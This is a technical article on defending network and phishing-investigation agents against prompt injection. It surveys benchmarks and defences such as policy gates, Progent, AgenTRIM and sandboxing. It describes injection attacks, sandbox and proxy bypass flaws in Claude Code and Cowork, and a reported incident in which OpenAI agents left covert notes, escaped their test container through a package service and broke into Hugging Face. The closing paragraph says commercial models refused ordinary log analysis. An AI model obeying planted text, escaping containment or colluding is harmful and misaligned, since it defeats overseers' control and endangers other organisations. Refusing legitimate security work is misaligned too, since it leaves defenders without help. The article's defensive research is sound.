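*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, July 2026) compares a gate with other defences. In the benchmark, an agent that helps run a company's network receives a task from an engineer, along with a ticket, log, alert or chat message, and proposes one tool call.

NetInjectBench has 130 scenarios. Forty are ordinary tasks without an attack, 40 contain an obvious malicious instruction, such as an order to ignore policy, and 40 contain a plausible false claim, for example that a manager has already approved a change. In the last ten, the company really has approved a change and the agent should make it. The agent has six simulated tools. Three read telemetry, logs and written procedures, one reads a map of the internal network, one opens a ticket, and one changes a device's configuration.

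The researchers used three small open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, so the 80 attacks produced 240 trials in each of seven settings:

- **No defence** runs whatever call the model proposes.
- **Safety instructions** tell the model that the attached text is untrusted and that a configuration change needs verified approval.
- **Self-Reminder** repeats the warning after the text.
- **Spotlighting** puts markers around the text and tells the model to treat everything between them as evidence.
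- **A two-pass judge** asks the same model to assess the proposed call without seeing the text.
- **A static allowlist** permits every tool except the one that changes configurations.
- **The policy gate** checks the company's approval records before a change.

The table shows how often the final action was unsafe, and how many approved changes each setting carried out.

| Setting | Unsafe, all attacks | Unsafe, obvious attacks | Unsafe, plausible attacks | Approved changes made |
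|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.5% | 67.5% | 97.5% | 30 of 30 |
| Safety instructions | 25.6% | 13.4% | 37.8% | 30 of 30 |
| Self-Reminder | 21.7% | 10.8% | 32.5% | Not tested |
| Spotlighting | 18.3% | 8.3% | 28.3% | Not tested |
| Two-pass judge | 10.0% | 5.0% | 15.0% | Not tested |
| Static allowlist | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0 of 30 |
| Policy gate | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30 of 30 |

The prompt-based defences helped, but their effect depended heavily on the model. With Spotlighting, Llama acted unsafely in 1.25% of attack trials and Qwen in 48.75%. A team that tests its prompt on one model and later switches to another could lose most of the protection without noticing.

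The judge did better than the prompts because it never received the planted text. But it did not receive the approval records either, so it could not confirm that a change was authorised. It was also not tested on approved changes, so how many legitimate changes it would have stopped is unknown.

### Why the allowlist failed in both directions

The allowlist checked only the tool's name. It refused all 30 approved changes because a change with a valid approval uses the same tool as one an attacker requested. A company that relied on it would have to make every configuration change by hand.

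It also left the network map available. In 12 of the 240 attack trials, the danger was exposing sensitive information, and the agent read the map in all 12, just as it had with no defence. Those 12 trials account for the whole 5%. Whoever wrote the list considered which tools could break something but overlooked what a read could reveal. The gate proposed in the LogJack study, which approves every read automatically, has the same gap.

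NetInjectBench's gate allows a configuration change only if the records show an approval, an open maintenance window and a change request number, and if the tool, device and patch all match the approved ones. Otherwise it substitutes a safe action, such as fetching logs. With these substitutions, the agent's final action was helpful in 99.2% of attack trials. In a separate check without a language model, the gate accepted ten valid approvals and rejected 90 with one or two errors, such as naming the wrong device. Shayoni and colleagues explain much less about how the gate decides whether the agent may read the network map.

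The result of 0 unsafe actions in 240 trials is not very surprising, because none of the attacks came with a valid approval record and the benchmark assumes that an attacker cannot alter those records. Under these conditions, a gate that requires a valid record will refuse every unapproved change unless its code has a fault. The researchers calculate that the true rate of unsafe actions is probably below 1.58%, but this applies only to attacks like the ones they tested. The gate would not stop an attacker who could file a change request and get it approved.

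The evidence on wrongful refusals is limited to ten approved changes with accurate records. In a real company, an engineer may have agreed to a change by phone and forgotten to update the system. Each scenario also ends after one tool call, so the benchmark leaves out planted text returned by an earlier, harmless search, which is how most planted text would reach an investigation agent. Since the benchmark scores only actions, an agent that fetched some logs and then wrote a false diagnosis would count as safe.

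A gate also has fewer records to check an investigation's tool calls against. Companies already record approvals for configuration changes, but investigators don't file a request before looking up another employee's sign-ins. A gate for investigations therefore needs another way to determine what a particular case requires.

### Progent: policies written for each task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write a new policy for each task. Like PAuth, it derives permissions from the user's request, but it runs between the agent and its tools, so the outside services do not have to take part.

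A Progent policy is a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool if the arguments meet certain conditions. A condition can require an exact value, set a numerical limit, or test whether a value is on a list or matches a text pattern. For the phishing case, one rule might allow a sign-in query only if the account belongs to the employee who reported the email and the query covers at most two days. Progent checks forbidding rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. When it blocks a call, by default it returns an explanation to the agent, which can then try something else.

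The model writes the initial policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read any outside text. After each tool call, the model decides, without seeing the result, whether the result might justify a different policy. If so, it reads the result and drafts an update, and planted text can then influence it.

Ordinary software therefore compares the draft with the current policy. If A(P) is the set of all tool calls that policy P allows, and P′ is the draft, the software tests whether

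A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

If a draft allows no new calls, it takes effect automatically. If it would allow at least one, Progent holds it for approval, even if the draft also removes ten permissions. Progent checks for new calls with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. No model takes part in the check, so between approvals the agent's permissions can only stay the same or shrink.

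In the researchers' example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The initial policy allows only a search for that email. One task on the list is to send a summary of recent emails over Slack, so the model drafts a wider policy and Progent asks for approval. The agent then finds the user's Slack name, and the policy narrows automatically to allow Slack messages only to that name. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Even if the model follows this instruction and adds permission to send email, Progent will hold the change for approval.

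### What Progent achieved on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a widely used benchmark for prompt injection, with 97 ordinary tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work, and 629 versions that contain an attack. In the current version of the paper, Progent reduced the rate of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent did its tasks about as well as before. OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, was both the agent and the policy writer.

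Progent achieved this while the researchers automatically approved every request for wider permissions, to represent a careless user. When they switched off policy updates, 2.5% of attacks succeeded. Much of the protection therefore came from the initial policy, which the model wrote before it had read anything an attacker could control.

Progent's guarantee also no longer holds when updates are approved automatically, because nothing then prevents a bad one. The 1.0% figure depends on how well the policy writer chooses updates, as well as on the solver. The rate was higher with other models as the policy writer, but stayed below 5%. Attacks aimed at the policy writer, such as an instruction to allow all tools, raised the rate only slightly.

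Progent's failures on ASB, another benchmark, are more worrying for investigations. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%, but most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions resembled those of the tools the task needed. An attacker can disguise a malicious request in a similar way in a phishing investigation, because checking one more link looks like part of the job.

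Shi and colleagues also excluded two AgentDojo attacks that persuade the agent to recommend a different hotel, because the attacks need no permission beyond what the task requires. Persuading an agent that a phishing email is harmless also needs no extra permission, so a policy on tool calls cannot prevent it.

A loose policy can also show a low attack rate if none of the test attacks uses the extra access. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) mentions two benchmarks that address this more directly. Ajar measures how much privilege a defence leaves open, and AuthBench tests whether models can write the smallest set of permissions for a task.

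Progent's rules compare a call's arguments with fixed values, so, as with Rich Authorization Requests, the agent would need a new approval to check a forty-first recipient of the phishing email. A gate that consults trusted records, as NetInjectBench's does, could have one rule that allows a sign-in query for anyone on the mail server's delivery list for that email. The agent could then check new recipients without another approval. But the sender chooses the recipients, so the rule would also need to limit their number. Otherwise an attacker could get the agent to read the whole company's sign-in records by emailing everyone.

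### Hiding tools until the task needs them

A gate lets the model propose any call and blocks the bad ones. Some systems instead keep a tool off the model's list until it is needed, so the model can't propose calling it before then.

*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) combines the two methods. Before the agent is deployed, the software finds the agent's tools by reading the code and running test requests. It labels tools that only read as low-risk by default, and tools that change something as high-risk. While the agent proposes only reads, it keeps access to all the low-risk tools. When it proposes only high-risk calls, it can use just the tools it named, and a judge model must approve each call. If it proposes both kinds together, only the low-risk tools stay available and the high-risk ones have to wait.

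The judge receives a short summary of the task's progress, without the agent's reasoning. Another model call writes this summary from the user's request, the calls so far and their results. This prevents a misled agent from justifying its calls to the judge, but text planted in the results may still end up in the summary.

On AgentDojo, AgenTRIM reduced the attack success rate from 24.3% to 2.3%, and the agent completed 77% of its ordinary tasks, up from 71%. Each task took about 1.85 times as long and cost about twice as much. Both teams used GPT-4o, but the undefended agent was much less vulnerable here than in the Progent tests, so the final attack success rates do not show which system is better.

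In most of the attacks that got through AgenTRIM, planted text asked the agent to visit a website. Visiting a website counts as a read, so no judge examined the call. This attack appeared in all 21 Slack tasks and succeeded about half the time, while only three to five of the roughly 600 other attacks succeeded. The weakness is serious for an investigation agent because the hidden-text attack also works by getting the agent to open a link. Betser and colleagues acknowledge that some reads deserve a high-risk label, but when they labelled every tool high-risk, the agent completed far fewer tasks. A SOC would have to choose individual reads to protect, starting with any that send a web address outside the organisation.

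Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, hide tools more strictly, in a method they call risk-aware causal gating. A developer describes what each tool needs before it can run and what it produces. The software uses these descriptions to find a chain of tools that leads from the current state of the task to its goal, and shows the model only the tools for the next step. It chooses the chain with the lowest score:

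score = total cost of the tools + λ × total risk of the tools

A low-risk tool has a risk of 0, a medium-risk tool 1 and a high-risk tool 4. The developer sets λ, and a higher value makes the software accept a longer chain to avoid a dangerous tool. Medium-risk and high-risk tools also stay hidden until a trusted step has established a particular fact. For instance, the tool for sending email appears only once the recipient has been confirmed.

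Iyer and Babu tested this with seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. No planted instruction led to a high-risk call. A version that chose the shortest chain regardless of risk allowed such calls in 25% of trials. Both rates were the same for all seven models because the outcome depended on which tools the models were shown. Iyer and Babu built the benchmark themselves, and the 25% reflects its design, since a quarter of the attack tasks contained a shortcut through a dangerous tool.

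The protection disappears if an attacker can forge the fact that reveals a tool. When Iyer and Babu let planted text forge it, the rate of high-risk calls returned to 25%. A poorly chosen fact can also weaken the protection. In the benchmark, reading an email can establish that its deletion is approved. Iyer and Babu specify that such approvals must come from verified data or the user, never from the email's text, but a developer who copied the setting without that rule would let any incoming email unlock its own deletion.

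This method also needs a goal whose completion software can check. That is easy for "Produce a summary of this email" but hard for "Find out who else was affected", because nobody can list in advance the facts that a complete answer would include.

Hiding a tool can also cost security teams a warning. When a gate refuses an attempt to upload an unrelated file, the refusal is logged and may be the first sign that an email contains planted instructions. If the agent never sees the upload tool, it may never make the attempt. A SOC could hide the tools a case cannot need and gate the rest, so that it still gets warnings about the tools an attacker is most likely to want.

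### Fixing the plan before reading the evidence

Planted text does the most damage when it changes what the agent does next. In *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) recommend preventing this with a design called plan-then-execute. A planner, usually a capable model, turns the user's request into a full list of steps before the agent reads any outside text. An executor, which can be a cheaper model or ordinary code, then carries out the steps. It should have access only to the tool for the current step.

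This works well for a routine phishing report, because the planner can write down the eight steps as soon as the report arrives. A fixed plan contains no second link lookup after the sign-in query, so it would also stop the hidden-text attack.

The plan does not protect the information passed between steps. Del Rosario and colleagues give the example of a plan to find a company report online, summarise it and email the summary to the chief executive. An attacker who controls the website cannot add a step, but can put a malicious link in the report and have the agent deliver it. In the phishing case, planted text could distort the case note at step 7 or the verdict at step 8.

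CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, also controls where information goes. According to Shi and colleagues, CaMeL works out from the user's request which operations should run and how data should pass between them, so untrusted data cannot change the course of the program. In the phishing case, such a plan could allow sign-in results to go only into the case note.

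Shi and colleagues object that CaMeL requires changes to the agent's internal design and makes the agent less useful. Betser and colleagues also report a loss of usefulness, and say that CaMeL and a similar system take roughly three to nine times as long as an undefended agent. These comparisons are approximate because Betser and colleagues took the figures from other papers, which used different models.

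Investigations pose a more basic problem, because evidence is supposed to change the next step. Suppose the domain lookup at step 6 shows that the same person registered ten other domains, one of which imitates the company's own sign-in page. A good analyst would immediately check whether any employee had visited that domain, but an agent with a fixed plan would finish its case note and close or escalate the original alert.

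A planner can prepare for some discoveries by including conditions, such as "if the registrant owns other domains, search the web logs for them". Each added condition makes the plan more like an ordinary SOAR playbook, and the plan will still miss anything the planner did not foresee. Letting the planner revise the plan partway through restores the agent's ability to follow leads, but a planner that has read the evidence can again be manipulated by text planted in it.

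Del Rosario and colleagues describe a compromise similar to the earlier suggestion of having a sub-agent without tools read the email. A separate, "quarantined" model reads the untrusted text, and the planner receives only data in a strict format. In the example, the planner would receive the ten domain names and their registration dates, and could then add a search of the web logs.

An attacker could still influence where the investigation goes, for instance by registering the domains in an innocent person's name, but the strict format makes it much harder to add a different kind of action, such as an upload. A gate can then check the revised plan the way it checks a single call. It could automatically allow new searches of the organisation's own logs, up to a limit, and hold any step that sends data out or collects information about a named person.

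### When a person has to approve

All these designs send some decisions to a person, and Del Rosario and colleagues recommend this for any critical or irreversible action. It works only if the person considers each request, which becomes less likely as the number of requests grows.

On AgentDojo, 6% of Progent's policy updates needed approval. Even at that rate, analysts at a SOC that handles 200 reports a day would receive 96 approval requests a day if the agent updated its policy eight times per report. The real number could well be higher, because a new lead usually requires new access, whereas in many AgentDojo tasks the goal is clear from the start.

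Shi and colleagues also report that no attack succeeded when a simulated careful reviewer checked the initial policy and every expansion. This reviewer would never allow unrestricted payments and would always reject an attacker's address. Perfect review could therefore reduce the attack success rate on this benchmark from 1.0% to zero. Real analysts would fall somewhere between that reviewer and the user who approves everything, but the experiment does not show where.

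In Bono's trial, plausible but false verdicts misled real analysts, which is evidence that analysts can trust a persuasive explanation even when it is wrong. Approving by habit is a different problem, but an approval request that includes the agent's reasons risks misleading analysts in the same way as the false verdicts. The gate could instead show the analyst the facts it checked and where each one came from. For a file submission, it might show the sender, the file type and the hash lookup result, and give the agent's explanation only on request.

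Better rules can also reduce the number of approval requests. An analyst can approve sign-in queries for all forty people on a delivery list in one decision instead of forty. If nobody in the SOC would have a good reason to allow a public upload, the gate should refuse it without asking an analyst.

An organisation can measure habitual approval by occasionally inserting a test request that an analyst should reject, such as submitting a file unrelated to the case. The gate would block the call whatever the analyst decided. If analysts approve many of these tests, the team should send them fewer requests or replace the approval with a firm rule.

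## Sandboxes for agents that open hostile files and browse the web

A policy gate checks the calls an agent proposes, but an approved call can lead to actions that nobody proposed. Suppose the phishing agent asks to extract the text of an attached PDF, and the gate confirms that the file belongs to the case. If the PDF exploits a flaw in the program that opens it, the attacker's code runs with that program's access and can read files and open network connections without another tool call. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits this damage by restricting which files, networks and credentials the program and any program it starts can reach.

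A sandbox also limits commands that the model writes. A gate has to predict a command's effects from its text, whereas the operating system enforces a sandbox's limits while the command runs. The command can't reach files outside the sandbox, even if misleading content prompted it, the model made a mistake or the command has unforeseen effects.

### Four levels of isolation

Sandboxes differ mainly in how much they share with the host, the computer they run on. The most important shared part is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles programs' requests for files, memory and network connections.

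| Method | What it shares with the host | What an escape would usually require |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system restrictions | The kernel and most files, with some access removed | A gap in the rules, a kernel flaw, or an outside program that trusts a file written inside |
| Container | The kernel, though the container has its own files and list of processes | A kernel flaw or a careless setting, such as a shared folder that contains keys |
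| Container with gVisor | The kernel, behind a second one that gVisor runs as an ordinary program | A flaw in gVisor and usually another in the host |
| Small virtual machine | The hardware, plus any folders or services attached to the machine | A flaw in the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, or in something attached |

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three of these methods. On the claude.ai website, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code, the coding agent, uses operating-system restrictions on the developer's computer. Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine because Anthropic does not expect Cowork's users to judge whether a command is safe.

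A virtual machine is the best of the four for opening a suspicious attachment, since the file may be designed to escape its sandbox. It takes a few seconds longer to start than the others, but that matters little in an investigation. A bigger drawback for a SOC is that security software on the host can't monitor what happens inside the virtual machine. Anthropic's business customers raised this problem about Cowork, and so far the company lets administrators export event logs afterwards, which it concedes is not live monitoring.

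The label "virtual machine" also doesn't specify which parts of an agent run inside it. Anthropic first ran all of Cowork's agent in a virtual machine, then moved the part that communicates with the model outside, because the whole product was unusable when the virtual machine failed to start. It moved local MCP servers out too.

SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026) reports that the security company Armadin gained full control inside Cowork's virtual machine on Windows and removed its network limits. The attack starts with code already running on the host, so Anthropic does not count it as a security issue. It shows that the network limits are only as safe as the program that sets them, but not that a hostile file inside the virtual machine could reach the host.

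### Claude Code's file and network limits

Claude Code originally asked for permission before most commands. Users approved about 93% of these requests and paid less attention as the requests accumulated. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes the sandbox the company added in October 2025, which lets commands run without a prompt as long as they stay within two sets of limits.

The file limits let commands write only to the project's folder, a temporary folder and any others the user adds. But commands can read almost every file on the computer, including those that hold passwords and keys, unless the user blocks access.

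The network limits stop the command from connecting directly to the internet. Its traffic has to go through a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks each destination against a list of approved domains. The list starts empty, and Claude Code normally asks the user about each new domain.

A sandbox's network limits and file limits depend on each other. Without network limits, a misled agent could read private keys and send them to an attacker. Without file limits, it could alter a program that later runs outside the sandbox and use that program to reach the network.

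An Anthropic exercise in February 2026 shows why the limits are necessary. A researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt mixed ordinary set-up steps with instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Training Claude to favour its user's instructions could not help, because these instructions came from the user. The default file limits would not have helped either, because they let commands read such credentials. The network limits would have stopped the transfer unless the employee approved the address.

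In Anthropic's own use, the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. This figure measures convenience, and Anthropic gives no comparable figure for attacks stopped. The reduction depends on the mode that approves sandboxed commands automatically, because the other mode keeps the usual prompts.

According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, so an administrator has to turn it on. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the administrator has changed a setting. Claude may also try to run a command outside the sandbox after it fails inside, unless a second setting prevents this.

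The sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude's own file and web tools run outside it, as do local MCP servers. A SOC that connects Claude Code to its log store through a local MCP server would therefore have to run the whole agent in a container or virtual machine to restrict both the server and the built-in tools.

### Flaws at the edge of the sandbox

Two flaws affected Claude Code's network limits. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* reports that a setting meant to block all outbound traffic allowed all of it. Anthropic fixed that flaw on 26 November 2025, five weeks after the sandbox's release. In the second flaw, the proxy and the operating system could interpret the same hostname differently, so the proxy could approve one destination while the computer connected to another.

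Anthropic says it fixed the second flaw on 31 March 2026, three days before the researcher Aonan Guan reported it. Guan objects that Anthropic did not warn Claude Code users about the first flaw or mention the second in its release notes. A team that relied on the faulty setting had no way to know that its network limits had been off.

Other flaws arose because a program outside the sandbox trusted something that code inside had written. GCVE's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) describes how sandboxed code could create a settings file that was missing when Claude Code started. Commands in that file would later run with access to the host. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-39861* (2026) describes how two programs could together write outside the project's folder, though neither could do so alone. Sandboxed code could place a link in the folder that pointed somewhere else, and Claude Code's own file writer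 would follow it.

Anthropic has fixed these flaws, but similar ones keep appearing. *Claude Code below 2.1.251 let code in its Bash sandbox redirect* (rulestack, 2026) describes one from November that affected file edits on Macs. *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports the same general weakness in several companies' agents.

Claude Code also used to read a project's settings before asking the user whether to trust the folder. A malicious project could therefore run code as soon as a developer opened it. Anthropic received three reports of this kind between mid-2025 and January 2026, and Claude Code now waits for the user's answer.

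Investigators face both risks when they handle evidence. Opening a suspect's project folder can run code, and files that leave the sandbox may be as dangerous as those that went in. For example, if an agent converts a hostile attachment into a web page for an analyst, the analyst's browser runs outside the sandbox but trusts a file from inside it. A plain-text copy would be much safer.

### Keeping keys outside the sandbox

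Credential brokering prevents code in a sandbox from stealing a key by keeping the key out of the sandbox. A proxy outside the sandbox holds the key and adds it to approved requests, so neither the model nor any command it runs ever has it.

The web version of Claude Code keeps the real GitHub token outside the sandbox. Inside the sandbox, the agent has a limited credential that works only with Anthropic's proxy. When the agent sends new code, the proxy checks the credential and confirms that the code is going to the permitted branch of the project. It then attaches the real token and forwards the request to GitHub.

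The desktop version can give commands a placeholder instead of a real key. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key in requests to approved services. It must decrypt the traffic to do this, which requires an experimental setting. If that setting is off, the service receives the placeholder and rejects the request, so the key is not exposed.

A more dangerous oversight is failing to name the services that should receive a key, because the proxy will then insert the key in requests to every approved domain. Code in the sandbox could send the placeholder to an approved site where the attacker has an account, and the proxy would deliver the real key. Each key should therefore have its own list of permitted destinations.

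The separate program suggested earlier for VirusTotal lookups is a broker of this kind. Code in a hostile attachment could waste the lookup quota, but it could not copy the key and use it elsewhere.

### What an approved service still allows

Brokering prevents the theft of a key but not its misuse. Even if no key is stolen, an agent can send data out through a service its network limits allow, as Anthropic learned from an outside report about Cowork.

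Cowork had to reach Anthropic's API, the interface through which programs use Claude, so its list of approved domains included the API's domain. An attacker could hide instructions and an API key for the attacker's account in a file in the user's folder. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the key to upload them to the attacker's account. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the list.

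Anthropic concluded that approving a domain gives an agent access to every function there, including uploads to strangers' accounts. It fixed the flaw with a proxy that accepts requests to Anthropic's API only if they carry the session's own token. The same rule would suit an agent that investigates phishing through urlscan.io or VirusTotal, because it would prevent a misled agent from using the attacker's account.

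It would not stop the hidden-text attack, which uses the right account at an approved service, so the broker would still have to check the submitted link.

Claude Code's proxy does not decrypt traffic by default, so it checks destinations by the name the program gives. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to disguise where it is connecting, and recommends a proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic where this risk matters.

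Rules for an agent that controls a browser are harder to write, because its tool calls are clicks and keystrokes. A click at a given position on the screen could open an article or submit a form. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a system that applies its rules to the web requests the clicks produce. A request identifies the site and the action, so ordinary software can check it against the rules.

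### Approved sites and unfamiliar ones

A list of approved domains suits a coding agent, which mostly needs a few package and code-hosting sites. But an investigation agent needs to visit sites that can't be listed in advance, because phishing links usually lead to sites that nobody at the company has heard of, and open-source research often depends on finding new sources.

Asking an analyst to approve each new domain would not solve the problem, because the analyst would have to judge whether a site is safe before the investigation had established anything about it, and a single page may load material from dozens of domains. Removing the list of allowed domains would let a misled agent send private data anywhere. Blocking the internet altogether, as Anthropic did for its evaluations, is not an option for an agent that has to browse the web.

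A better solution is to split the work between two agents. The one that browses the web holds no private data, has no credentials and cannot reach the internal network, so it can visit any public site with little risk to the company. The other reads the sign-in logs and doesn't need web access. Neither agent then has all three parts of Willison's "lethal trifecta".

### A split design for the phishing case

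For the reported email, ordinary code could coordinate the work as follows:

1. It extracts the links and attachment and gives each link a number.
2. It starts a fresh virtual machine for the browsing worker and passes it one link. The worker does not receive the rest of the email, the recipient's name or any credential. Its network connection reaches the public internet but no company system.
3. It opens the attachment in a second virtual machine with no network connection, because the attachment may be a confidential document.
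4. Each worker fills in a fixed form. The code checks every answer's type, length and permitted values, then deletes both machines.
5. An internal worker receives the checked answers, queries the company's logs and drafts the case note. It has no internet connection.

The link itself may still identify the recipient. Removing the identifying part could stop the page from loading, so an organisation has to decide whether to accept the disclosure.

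Planted content can still influence the internal worker through the answers in the browsing worker's form. The table shows what an attacker could do with each kind of answer.

| Answer | What the attacker could still do |
|---|---|
| Domains the page contacted | Include an innocent company's domain so that the agent proposes blocking it |
| Whether the page asks for a password | Show a harmless page to visitors who look like security tools |
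| Company the page imitates, chosen from a list | Mix several logos to get a wrong answer |
| Hash of a downloaded file | Serve a slightly different file each time, so that the hash matches no known malware |
| Summary in free text | Write instructions to the internal worker |
| Screenshot | Put the instructions in the picture |

Only an analyst should see the free text and the screenshot. The other answers can be false, but they have little room for an instruction. Domain names have the most room, since each can be up to 253 characters long. Ordinary code can avoid that risk by searching the web logs for each domain and giving the model only a result such as "domain 2 had three visitors". The code should also take the list of domains from the proxy's records instead of from the browsing worker, because the page may have caused the worker to report the wrong ones.

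Anthropic warns that a main agent may trust findings more when they come from a sub-agent than when they come from raw web text. The internal worker's instructions should therefore describe the answers as unverified claims. As with Microsoft's triage agent, a false answer could still contribute to a wrong verdict. The software should keep the alert open when the answers conflict with other evidence, for example when the answer is that the page "does not ask for a password" but three visitors' accounts had suspicious sign-ins within the hour.

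Information can also leak in the other direction. An investigation may need a second web visit after the log search. The internal worker must not write the address for that visit, because the hidden-text attack would then work again and the browsing worker would send out the names. The internal worker could instead ask for a link by its number.

Even a number leaks some information if the attacker owns the pages and sees which one the worker visits. A choice among eight links reveals up to log₂ 8 = 3 bits, enough to answer a yes-or-no question about the logs. Twenty such choices could reveal 60 bits, or about seven characters of text. Limiting each case to two or three extra visits would keep this leak very small.

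The main drawback of the design is that it loses detail. A person reading the page might notice an odd phrase that links it to an earlier attack, but the form has no field for such a phrase. The browsing worker can record such observations for the analyst, who can then open a new line of inquiry.

Some sources show little to visitors without an account. The browsing worker can use a research account through the broker, provided the account contains no private messages and isn't linked to real employees. A misled worker could still post from the account, so the broker should block posting.

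### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. An unreleased research model did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI had turned off many of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

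Each agent worked in a container without direct internet access. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents could reach outside their containers only to install software packages, through OpenAI's internal Artifactory service. Artifactory was connected to both the containers and the internet, where it could download packages.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents had already misused this service in May. They used it to leave notes for one another, although most were supposed to work alone, and found a way to send internet requests through it. In early July their activity knocked the service offline. OpenAI rebuilt it and restarted the tests. On 8 July the agents used a previously unknown flaw to get through again.

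OpenAI's technical report describes how an agent took control of the virtual machine around its container on 9 July. The agent tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it. It then went through Artifactory, a shared service it could still reach, which could make the connection on its behalf, much like the compiler in Hardy's confused deputy example.

The agents then searched for answers to their test. They found 14 Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed publicly, and used them along with unknown flaws to enter the company's systems. They ran code on 41 of its production machines, obtained some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories.

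Hugging Face had a similar weakness. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a malicious dataset ran code on a machine that processes users' files. From there, the intruder collected credentials and moved into several internal systems. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. The phishing agent's attachment worker also opens strangers' files, so it should have no credentials and no route to the internal network.

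Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, before it knew whose model was responsible. OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity on 19 July and linked it to the intrusion the next day. OpenAI had missed earlier chances. One of its teams had noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access in late May, and on 27 June staff who investigated an alert decided not to stop the test.

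Hugging Face closed the flaws in its file processing, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. OpenAI removed Artifactory from the test environment and now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines. It also added two independent layers of network control, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding system, so that a single failure should not open a route to the internet.

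OpenAI now also monitors the models' written reasoning during such tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. However, it improved those monitors using what it learned from this incident, so they may be worse at catching a different kind of escape.

Few investigation agents will behave like these. OpenAI later found that its normal product instructions and software could reduce attempts to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But however the model tends to behave, a hostile attachment can contain code that searches for the same ways out of the sandbox. An organisation should therefore list every service that its sandboxes can reach, such as package stores, shared caches and file drops, and test each one as part of the boundary. Workers on different cases should not share any location they can write to.

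Hugging Face wanted AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the intrusion, but the commercial models it tried first refused because the logs contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2 and ran the analysis on its own computers, which also kept the logs, and the stolen credentials in them, inside the company.
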